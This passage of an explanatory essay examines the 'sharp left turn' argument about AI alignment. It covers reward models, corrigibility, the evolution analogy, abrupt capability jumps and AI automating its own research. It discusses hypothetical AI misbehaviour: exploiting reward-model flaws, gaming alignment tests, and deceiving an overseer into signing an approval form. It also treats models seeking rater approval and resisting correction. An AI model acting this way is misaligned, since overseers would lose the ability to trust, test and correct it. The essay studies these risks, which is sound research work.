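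The design of reward models supports this. Developers often build one by adding a small network, or even a single linear layer, to a large language model. With a linear layer, the reward is a weighted sum of numbers inside the model, *r* = *w* · *h*, where *h* is the model's internal state and *w* is a list of learned weights. This works well with relatively little training, which suggests that the large model already represents most of the information needed to make the judgement. Millidge adds that, as far as he can see, language models can tell ethical situations from unethical ones about as well as people can. He finds this unsurprising because people love to discuss values and their discussions are in the training text.

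There is also a theoretical reason to expect judging an outcome to be easier than achieving it. Checking a mathematical proof generally takes far less work than finding one. Similarly, a person can recognise that a city without traffic accidents would be good without knowing how to create one. Millidge makes a similar point about children, who know what they want and can tell when even an unfamiliar situation isn't going their way, long before they are good at changing it. He thinks most of adults' problems come from not knowing what they want or being unable to achieve it, and few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.

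Uncertainty about values is also easier to handle than uncertainty about how to achieve something. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it. It will miss some opportunities, but Millidge thinks this is sensible for a very powerful system. Caution won't solve the problem of how to achieve something, because the AI has to explore while guarding against the right risks.

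These points make it likely that advanced AI will be able to judge many situations as people would. But the comparison with proofs is weaker than it seems, because a proof contains every step needed to check it, while a plan for reorganising an economy doesn't contain all its consequences. A person who approves of the stated outcome may have missed the harmful ones. People also misjudge bad situations as good, as when whole populations have supported persecution. Millidge also cites AI agents' struggles with long tasks, but that evidence is about the agents of 2024, and it weakens as agents improve.

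He concedes that a reward model can have weaknesses that an unconstrained policy will find if it optimises directly against the model, especially when the policy is much more powerful than the reward model, as it typically is. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one strange output in a million a very high score. This hardly affects its accuracy on ordinary outputs, but a policy strongly optimised for high scores may end up producing the strange output all the time.

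Millidge also says he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in an AI that acts partly from learned habits. He thinks it is trivial to make an explicit planner pursue a given value function, and that the difficulty lies in the parts of the AI that act without planning.

### Understanding values and holding them

A con artist has to understand very well what his victims want, but he uses that knowledge to take their money. An AI could likewise understand human values well enough to answer any question about them correctly, without that understanding determining what it tries to do.

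Millidge's evidence is mostly about whether AI systems understand our values, and he concludes that they are less and less likely to misunderstand them as they grow more capable. Soares can accept all of this. He notes that chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make a more intelligent chimp any more likely than a more intelligent squirrel to give up its hunger drive. The arguments on Soares's side even imply that AI systems will understand our values well. What people value is a fact about the world, so an AI that is wrong about it will make wrong predictions about people, and those get corrected.

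| Argument | Understanding what people want | Being motivated by it |
|---|---|---|
| Reality corrects false beliefs | Should improve along with other knowledge | Gets no correction where a different goal passes every test |
| Competence is an attractor | Comes with general competence | Left open, whether the existing goal is good or bad |
| Capability lowers almost any loss | Helps with most training tasks | May lose out where the reward is flawed |
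| Capable agents fix their own mistakes | Improves after training too | Errors persist unless the agent already objects to them |
| Judging is easier than doing | Directly supported | Supported only if training ties action to judgement |
| Models learn values from text | Directly supported | Not established |

Nothing in the right-hand column proves that an AI's motives will be bad. If training did instil the intended goal, the attractor argument would give no reason to expect that goal to change. Only Bushnaq's argument about the loss implies that the goal is likely to be wrong in the first place, and that argument most needs measurements of real training.

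A model's understanding of values could make them easier to instil. Developers could have a language model classify actions as honest or dishonest, then use its answers as the reward for training an agent. If the agent already has a concept of honesty, training only has to connect its behaviour to that concept, which could take far fewer examples than building the concept from scratch. This is the strongest practical argument in Millidge's case. But the agent might instead learn a long list of special cases, or learn to do whatever the classifier accepts.

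A test of behaviour might not reveal which of these happened. In an earlier version of his argument, Bushnaq wrote that an AI that games a test of alignment has to understand what the testers want, but doesn't need to care about it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes the same distinction between a model that behaves well where people can check it and one that does so for the right reasons, and can therefore be trusted where they can't. According to that essay, the models of its time were still simple enough for people to directly review what they did. Once people can no longer do that, they would have to rely much more on a model having the right reasons.

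### A desire to be corrected

The model that encouraged dependence would be less worrying if it also wanted its trainers to correct it. If it discovered its desire to encourage dependence, it could tell the trainers and let them train the desire away. The trainers would then serve as an outside standard, as the failed bridge simulation did for the logarithm, and the model would have its own reason to meet that standard.

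*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes an argument of this kind that Paul Christiano made about corrigible AI. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it has a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will persist or get worse. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly itself. It only has to know roughly what the overseer wants to know that the overseer would want the errors fixed. Corrigibility would then be an attractor too, and developers would only have to make an AI approximately corrigible.

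Bushnaq responds to this reply that the wish to have the right values is itself a desire, which developers first have to instil cleanly enough for it to dominate the AI's decisions. All the earlier problems apply to instilling it. For example, raters can reward a model for sounding open to correction, and a model that learned to value their approval would then improve itself in ways that win approval. The attractor would be much more plausible if people could detect every incorrigible motive and train against it, but the motive behind an action is one of the hardest things to measure.

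The answer doesn't completely defeat the reply. Christiano's argument requires only that one desire be instilled roughly, which may be much easier than instilling every human value exactly. The argument works best for mistakes the agent can recognise. A corrigible assistant that misunderstood how its overseer likes reports written would ask, or accept being told. But if it misunderstood what counts as correction, and thought a signed approval form was enough, it might deceive the overseer into signing the form and see nothing to fix.

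Much current research depends on which kind of mistake is more common. Jeremy Gillen writes in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the idea of a corrigibility basin motivates much of the alignment work on today's methods. Engineers plan to test a system, understand its problems and design fixes, and they need it to be corrigible because agents that aren't corrigible generally have incentives to interfere. As his title indicates, Gillen thinks the image of a basin misleads people about this process.

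Max Harms proposes making the target as simple as possible. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that an AI's only objective should be to defer to human control, with no added moral values or rule against causing harm. Developers would reward it for being willing to shut itself down or give up power, whereas he thinks almost all current training also rewards models for persisting and acquiring resources. With a single objective, the AI would at least have no other goal to weigh against correction. But Harms has acknowledged that the image of a basin hides a critical difficulty in his plan, and that his first mathematical version of the objective would give an AI an incentive to ruin the universe.

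## Does human evolution support the claim?

The arguments for the asymmetry so far rest on theory and imagined cases, but Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a historical example, human evolution. It is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and they think it went the way they expect AI training to go. Humans gained abilities far beyond anything natural selection had favoured in their ancestors, but did not come to care about spreading their genes.

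### The analogy

In this analogy, natural selection is the training process and humans are the trained system. The objective is inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, both through its own children and through relatives it helps. A woman's child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting a given gene copy from her, and her sister's child has a one-in-four chance of carrying the same copy. Helping her sister raise two extra children therefore adds about as much to her fitness as having one more child herself. The distribution shift is the change from the conditions in which our ancestors evolved to the human-made world of farms, cities and factories.

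Capabilities survived this shift. As Soares points out, humans reached the Moon without many generations of natural selection for better rocket engineers. But our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't reason about genes. Modern humans can, yet they still eat and have sex for the same reasons. They also invented contraception, which lets them enjoy sex without having children.

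The essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* describes taste buds as an adaptation to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, which people still have in a world of cheap chocolate. Organisms act on the drives that evolution gave them rather than calculating which action would best spread their genes.

Soares uses this history to support both parts of his prediction: that AI's abilities will grow rapidly across many fields, and that alignment will fail to keep up. The two parts need separate treatment because someone could explain the speed of human progress and still see contraception as a reason to worry about alignment.

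### Culture as a one-time bottleneck

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that both halves of the example have causes specific to evolution. He begins with speed. An animal learns throughout its life but passes only its genes to the next generation, which has to start learning from scratch. Selection changes the mix of genes very slightly each generation.

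Culture gave humans a way around this. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates per evolutionary step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn passes into culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Comparing a brain's update with an evolutionary step is crude, but if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still advance 100 times as fast.

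On this account, human brains improved gradually rather than suddenly, but almost everything people learned was lost. Once they could pass on a useful fraction of it, progress sped up enormously.

Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, in which gradient descent adjusts the model's weights directly. They don't run billions of steps of learning inside a model, delete the result and make one small change to the design. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power in total to tune the design of GPT-4 as it used for the final run. He also cites a method with two levels of learning that used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner level. Later researchers removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance.

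Developers train each new model from scratch, which looks like the waste in evolution, but they lose little by it because each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing all the computation from earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest model's total.

To repeat the human case by the same mechanism, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

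- deliberately create an inner learning process whose own objective makes no mention of human values
- give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process
- let it run without supervision or limits

He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from that.

### Different training runs

Pope argues that the contraception example shows two training runs with different data producing different behaviour. A person's brain learns from birth, through rewards and prediction errors, so someone who grew up in modern London had different training from someone who grew up on the savannah, even though evolution gave both the same basic learning system. He concludes that the example differs from the CoinRun agent, a single trained system that behaved differently after its surroundings changed.

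In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz asks why this should reassure anyone. He argues that if a system's values depend on the details of its training data, developers who keep training more capable systems on new data, with new methods, can expect new values. Pope finds this objection baffling because a system's alignment has to come from its training data and conditions, which developers choose.

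Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different situations. Developers choose the data for a training run they control, but an AI that keeps learning from its own work would produce some of its own training data, much as people grow up surrounded by earlier people's inventions.

### How much evidence is one case?

Pope accepts that AI capabilities could rise rapidly, because AI systems might speed up AI research or gather new data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, and he expects alignment techniques mostly to keep working through it. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on the details of a model's internal structure, because different designs probably contain different circuits.

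Mowshowitz thinks these two routes look a lot like culture. AI systems improving AI research would be like humans working out how to teach each other, and gathering data for later systems like preparing lessons for children. He also rejects Pope's three conditions, arguing that an inner learning process could be dangerous even if nobody created it on purpose, that it would only need to outperform the outer process on the relevant tasks, and that supervision could be present but ineffective. Pope replied that he had listed the conditions for repeating the evolutionary mechanism, and had never claimed that alignment could fail only that way.

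Mowshowitz's main argument is that most of us would feel reassured about AI if civilisation had developed through slow, steady gains over millions of years and people had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. If so, finding the opposite should make us at least somewhat more worried.

Pope's comment beneath the response puts the disagreement in terms of probability. Let *G* be the hypothesis that general features of optimisation cause sharp left turns, and let *E* be the fact that humans had one. Bayes' rule gives

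*P*(*G* | *E*) / *P*(not *G* | *E*) = [*P*(*G*) / *P*(not *G*)] × [*P*(*E* | *G*) / *P*(*E* | not *G*)]

Everyone in this debate agrees that *P*(*E* | *G*) is close to 1. On Pope's reading, Soares needs *P*(*E* | not *G*) to be close to 0, so that the human case would be surprising without some general cause. Pope thinks it is also close to 1, because the loss of learning at death explains the human case by itself. Someone who starts with 50% credence in *G* should move to about 91% if they set *P*(*E* | not *G*) at 0.1, but only to about 53% if they set it at 0.9.

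The human case is evidence for the claim only if the counterfactual, a slowly advancing civilisation that valued fitness, was a real possibility. Pope thinks it was almost impossible, given how evolution works. How much weight the human case deserves therefore depends on how well we understand why human progress took off.

Jan Kulveit thinks we don't understand human evolution well enough for Pope's argument to work. Animals pass on information in many ways besides genes, including teaching, imitation and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. In one part of the monkey brain, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another do the same, which could support a lot of imitation. If passing on learning was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that such a large benefit went unused for so long.

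His alternative is that culture began a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread and changed across many brains. This process led to the use of fire, symbolic language and large-scale cooperation. Humans may then have evolved to pass on more because there was now more worth passing on, which would make our unusual capacity for learning from each other a result of the change and not its cause. Kulveit imagines a world where an ancestor could cast a useful spell by reciting one exact 128-bit string. The ancestor might have had more than enough capacity to pass on the string but not have found it yet. Progress through such discoveries could be very abrupt, and AI systems might make similar discoveries by searching.

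One reader objected that these animal channels are far weaker than speech. Imitation conveys how to do something but not why it works, and young beavers don't learn to build better dams from the dam their parents built. Pope could also make the slightly weaker claim that before humans, generations built little on one another's learning. That seems right, and it leaves his explanation plausible, but not certain enough to put *P*(*E* | not *G*) at almost exactly 1. Kulveit's doubts don't help Soares much either. Kulveit is himself sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution, and if nobody knows why human progress took off, we can't tell whether the same causes are present in AI development.

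### Are humans misaligned with fitness?

Some writers reject the other half of the example, that humans are a failure of alignment at all.

Kaj Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never itself the target of selection. When soot darkened English cities, dark moths survived better than light ones, and when the pollution fell, the light moths did better again. "Selection for fitness" therefore meant selection for dark wings at one time and light wings at another. Similarly, if a breeder chose the lightest moths in every generation, the genes for lightness would have high fitness, but the breeder would be selecting for lightness, not for fitness.

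Sotala also thinks humans mostly still have the traits that selection did favour. People still want sex, and most still want children and want to protect them. Limiting family size is an old practice too. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births that anthropologists studied ended in infanticide. Families have long been larger where children are useful workers, as on farms, and smaller where they are a burden. So modern people may weigh the same desires much as earlier people did. An AI that developers trained consistently towards one aim might hold to it better than humans, whom selection shaped to want many things at once.

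A reader replied that selection favoured dark wings because they helped moths survive and reproduce. The reader also accepted that humans have kept their old drives. The worry is that the same drives now lead to far fewer children than before.

Sotala accepts that a drive can persist after its consequences have changed, so an AI trained to do something in one context might not do it in another. He rejects the stronger conclusion that the AI's behaviour is likely to depart so far from the goal that the goal is unrecognisable. Soares's argument depends on something close to that stronger conclusion, because a small departure wouldn't be a catastrophe.

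Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and finds that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape. He also argues that if intelligence often made species stop reproducing, we might have found ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants. The lack of ruins is weak evidence, though, because the simplest explanation is that no other species became intelligent enough to build them.

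The main reply to his gene count is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever their total number. Suppose a gene helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly lowers everyone's fertility. The gene will spread even if the population shrinks as a result. A large human population is therefore not in itself a success by the measure that selection acts on.

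Cannell defended his view in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with a LessWrong user called TekhneMakre. He agreed that many individuals care little about their fitness but thought we should judge the species as a whole. TekhneMakre replied that donating sperm is an easy way for a man to have many more children, yet few men are interested. Cannell pointed to men who donate eagerly for little or no pay, and to some who have committed crimes to father more children. Such men are rare, though, which supports TekhneMakre's point.

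TekhneMakre also argued that population growth is a poor test of what people care about. Technology gives people the power to pursue almost anything they want, and population growth has been one side effect. TekhneMakre eventually gave up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan and has no goal to be misaligned with. TekhneMakre still held that a process selecting hard for one thing had produced minds that try to do something else.

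Cannell also conceded that his comparison relies on a large population, in which unusual individuals mostly cancel out. If the first highly capable AI suddenly took over the world, the situation would be more like one medieval person gaining magical power over everyone else. He estimated a 50% to 90% chance that such a person's world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness, and acknowledged that similar odds for AI would mean a high risk of disaster.

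Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) defines the objective still more broadly, suggesting that selection favours whatever tends to exist and that humanity might do extremely well by this standard if it spreads to other galaxies. One reply was that selection can favour individuals who are driving their group to extinction. Another was that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so humans would probably want them whatever evolution had favoured. A misaligned AI might also be very good at surviving.

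A further comment on Grace's essay comes closest to explaining why the dispute persists. If future people replaced their DNA with some other material, it would be unclear whether they had kept to the objective or abandoned it. Every successful organism in the past had DNA, so history fits both "spread DNA" and "spread heritable patterns of any kind". The objective is underdetermined, as it was in CoinRun, but evolution has no designer who could say which one was intended. AI developers do have intentions, so the ambiguity that makes the human case hard to judge wouldn't excuse an AI that departed from them.

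Before any of these essays appeared, Soares had responded to similar objections in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) by splitting his claim in two. He presents the first claim, that humans regularly trade fitness for other things they value, as uncontroversial. The second, more controversial claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good. Someone may want two children along with a career, a nice house and time to play video games. An AI for which human welfare was likewise one aim among several might put most of its resources into the others. The evidence about birth rates and sperm donors supports the first claim well, but whether an AI would develop a similar mix of aims depends on how it was trained.

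### A designer who returns after 100,000 years

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to teach many detailed lessons. But in his review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he argues that Pope left out part of what made human progress possible. Pope concentrates on how people pass ideas on. Byrnes describes progress as a loop with three parts:

1. Generation: people come up with ideas and share them.
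2. Selection: they keep the ideas that seem true or useful.
3. Accumulation: they build new ideas on the ones they kept.

He calls the result autonomous learning. If a group of mathematicians spent a month locked in a building with pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. The chess program AlphaZero could also improve by itself, because the rules of chess determine exactly who has won. Mathematicians worked for centuries without software to check their proofs, so they must have relied on a sense of which ideas were plausible and fitted together. This sense also improves with practice, and people can use it in fields where there is no perfect way to check an answer.

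Pope thinks that autonomous learning works only where a system can judge its outputs better than it can produce them, and that chess and formal proofs are unusual in allowing this. In most fields, he expects the scores a system gives its own outputs to drift away from their real quality, after which further practice stops helping. He also thinks the need to collect new data is an important limit. Byrnes replies that it takes good judgement to decide which data to collect and how to interpret them, and that some scientists make far more progress than others from the same amount of measurement. How far AI systems can learn autonomously is an empirical question.

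The loop matters for alignment because every discovery gives the learner new options, and feedback from reality corrects its beliefs about those options but not its goals. Byrnes illustrates this without relying on natural selection, using a story about a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them a powerful learning system and drives such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tested groups of them in Africa, adjusted the design until they behaved as she wanted, and left.

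When Ev returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She never made them want fitness itself, and in the test environment this didn't matter, because the drives led to the right behaviour anyway. It mattered more and more as people gained power over their surroundings. The parts of the two analogies correspond as follows:

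| AI development | Evolution analogy | Designer story |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who set the rewards | No counterpart | Ev, who chooses the drives |
| Training | Natural selection over many generations | Learning within a human lifetime |
| The trained system | Humans | Adult humans, who continue to learn |
| Work without close human oversight | Human history | The 100,000 years of Ev's absence |

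This version avoids much of Pope's objection. Ev designs the learners once and then lets them learn, so she doesn't need to waste billions of steps of learning. Pope's point about separate training runs no longer counts against the analogy either, because the learners change the conditions in which they and their successors learn. The surprises also don't depend on a single jump when culture began. Byrnes expects Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years.

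Pope objects in general to attempts to rescue the analogy by putting programmers in evolution's place. He says the causes of a programmer's choices are so unlike the causes of evolution's "choices" that we can learn nothing about one from the other. This objection has less force against Byrnes, whose story relies on how people behaved after they had acquired their drives, not on how evolution produced those drives. But the designer and her surprise are both invented. As Byrnes admits, any of several aims could have led her to design the same humans, and whether she should be pleased with them depends on which aim she had.

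The story also assumes that Ev doesn't supervise anyone for 100,000 years. Developers could check an AI's work every day, inspect its internal computations and retrain it when its behaviour began to change. Byrnes agrees that real-time supervision would make a considerable difference, but he doubts it would last. He expects that people will eventually build AI systems that can run the whole loop alone, and that keeping a person involved at each step would make them much less useful. He also doesn't think testing before release can give high confidence, because it can't cover ideas the AI hasn't had yet.

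Ev also had little to work with when she specified her aims. A reader of the review pointed out that she gave humans a few crude drives, whereas language models learn from millions of personal accounts, court decisions and works of philosophy. Another suggested that goals based on concepts should carry over to new situations better than goals based on simple sensations such as sweetness. Both differences give AI developers an advantage over Ev. Byrnes replied that the question is whether an AI's motives would survive the changes that autonomous learning brings, and that this can't be determined from a model that hasn't been through those changes.

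### A possibility, but not a probability

Human evolution shows that a process can produce generally capable minds that do well by its measure under the original conditions without wanting what the process selected for. It also shows that those minds' own inventions can later lead them to behave in ways that no longer do well by that measure. Anyone who thinks that good results in training guarantee good behaviour later, or that an intelligent system will naturally adopt the intended goal, has to explain why humans are different.

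We can't infer from human evolution how often this would happen to AI systems trained by gradient descent. Humans are only one case, and evolution differs from gradient descent in ways that probably matter. Natural selection could influence behaviour only through genes, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that their drives could refer to. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce behaviour, in a model that may already represent what its developers want. On the other hand, selection depended on actual offspring, whereas developers often reward what looks good to human raters, and an AI can learn to exploit that. Nobody knows how much each difference changes the odds, and we can't learn this from human history, because it contains no minds trained by gradient descent.

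## Would the change be sudden?

Researchers can't rerun human evolution to find out why progress took off, but they can observe abrupt changes in AI training and repeat them. "Sudden" may refer to a circuit that forms quickly during training, a score on one test that jumps from one model to the next, or general capability, with a system quickly improving at many things at once. The sharp left turn is about general capability. An abrupt change in a circuit can leave most of what a model can do unchanged, and a test score can jump without any abrupt change inside the model.

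### Circuits that form abruptly

Induction heads, the circuits that continue repeated patterns in a text, form early and quickly. Olsson and colleagues tracked this by measuring how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. After about 2.5 billion training tokens, the advantage was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss), which means the models typically gave the right token at most 1.16 times as much probability at the later position. By 5 billion tokens, the advantage was roughly 0.4 nats, or about 1.5 times as much probability. It then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. For large models, the increase came 1–2% of the way through training.

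The change was visible in the models' predictions of single words. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got much better at finishing the word "Dursleys" after it had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This is a real and fairly general change, since almost every text repeats itself. But the heads form when the model can still do very little. Their timing is also less certain in the largest models, which the researchers examined at only 15 points in training. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Olsson and colleagues note that learning an ability such as arithmetic would make a microscopic difference to that curve, so particular skills could change abruptly even when the overall loss looks smooth.

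Another well-known case is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered in small networks learning arithmetic that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They trained a network on half of all the division problems for a "clock" with 97 numbers and tested it on the other half. The network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of solving the others until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to solve nearly all of them.

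*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens during the delay. The network it studies learned addition on a clock with 113 numbers, from 30% of the possible pairs. To add *a* and *b*, the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and scores every possible answer *c* with terms like cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which are largest when *c* is the correct sum. The finished network adds together the terms for five frequencies *w*, which makes the correct answer stand out.

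The researchers then went back through training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only those five frequencies, and how badly it did on its training problems without them. They found three phases, which they timed in epochs, or passes through the training data:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training answers and didn't use the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, it came to rely on them more and more, but its loss on the test problems stayed flat.
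- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded and the test loss suddenly fell.

The circuit therefore grew gradually for 8,000 epochs while the test results showed no sign of it. Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller. Memorised answers require larger weights than the circuit does, so weight decay removed the memorised answers once the circuit could do the task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026 follow-up, applies a similar analysis to two-layer networks and explains how particular frequencies come to dominate from random starting weights.

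The gradual change beneath the jump is encouraging. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to look for only because they had analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. Their networks also didn't grok without weight decay or something similar, and with enough data the training and test losses fell together. Language models train on far more varied data, so such long delays may be rare in them.

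### Scores that jump

The way researchers mark a test can create a jump in scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such abilities. This seemed to support the idea of a sudden change in capability.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the score is *p*¹⁰:

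| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily in the middle column, but in the last column it seems to learn almost nothing and then quickly master the task. Small tests make the change look even more sudden. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model with a 60% chance per step would score zero more than half the time, and researchers might conclude it lacked the ability altogether.

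In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most reported jumps result from how researchers score the answers. They gave models from the GPT-3 family multiplication and addition problems. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump suddenly in the largest models, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics that mark each answer as either right or wrong.

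Not every jump disappears this way. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 reply, measured the probability that models gave to the correct option in multiple-choice tests, and found that performance still began to rise only once a model's pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, which is below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time.

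In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size fell into two distinct groups, those that learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and those that didn't. The groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

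On this account, a single model either learns the method or misses it, while the odds of learning it change smoothly. When the researchers varied depth, they also found a minimum size, since no model with fewer than three layers succeeded. Developers of the largest models can't afford hundreds of training runs, so they may see a jump that depends partly on luck.

A jump that comes entirely from how the test is marked can still matter outside the test. If a cyberattack works only when all ten of its steps work, the last column of the table is the one that matters to its victims. The middle column is more useful for forecasting, because it shows progress while the attack still nearly always fails.

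### General capability in late 2026

A jump on one test is weak evidence of a jump in general capability, which researchers need to measure across many tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In its later data, which run to September 2026, the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace therefore changed once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

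METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it found that this horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer, so this measure wouldn't have shown a jump in capability after that.

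Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more abruptly. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026, 30.16% in July and 62.7% in September. The Epoch index would have gained about 7 points in those six months at its recent pace. The September score came from GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on the same day, with the same weights, when it ran with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing its context.

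So the broad measures show fast, fairly steady progress, without a discrete jump in general capability. But an average can hide a jump in one important skill, and the index's units are partly conventional. A straight line on the index becomes an exponential curve if we measure capability as *e* raised to the power of the index, and we can't tell from either version how much another 14 points would change what AI systems can do in the world.

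### Are AI systems improving themselves?

Steady trends could break if AI systems took over the work that produces those trends. This would be a form of autonomous learning, which Byrnes describes as a loop of generating, selecting and building on ideas.

AI laboratories report rapid progress towards automating their own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still choose the priorities.

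Selecting good ideas is harder to automate, and the evidence is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. An independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. AI agents given two unpublished research questions did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. AI systems now do much of the work inside the loop, but they can't yet run the whole loop without people.

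Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would make progress accelerate by itself. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. The loop sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing power, if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, which they put at about 1
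- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch index
- the points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which they put at about 6.5

The second number must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. The second number is then ln(4) / 16, or about 0.09 per point. Multiplying it by 6.5 gives about 0.56, which is below 1, so the loop speeds up research but can't keep accelerating on its own.

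This calculation is very rough and doesn't establish that a self-sustaining acceleration is far away. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker, but they also think the benefit per point is increasing. The return to research is uncertain too. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but cite another estimate of a tenfold annual improvement. If that were right and nothing else changed, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 0.07, below the current estimate. However, research effort has probably also grown faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up.

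An acceleration might also stop soon after it started. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that part free, training would still cost half as much as before, and further progress would depend on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call these short accelerations growth spurts. They expect them mainly in fields where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, so that an AI would gain narrow abilities long before broad ones.

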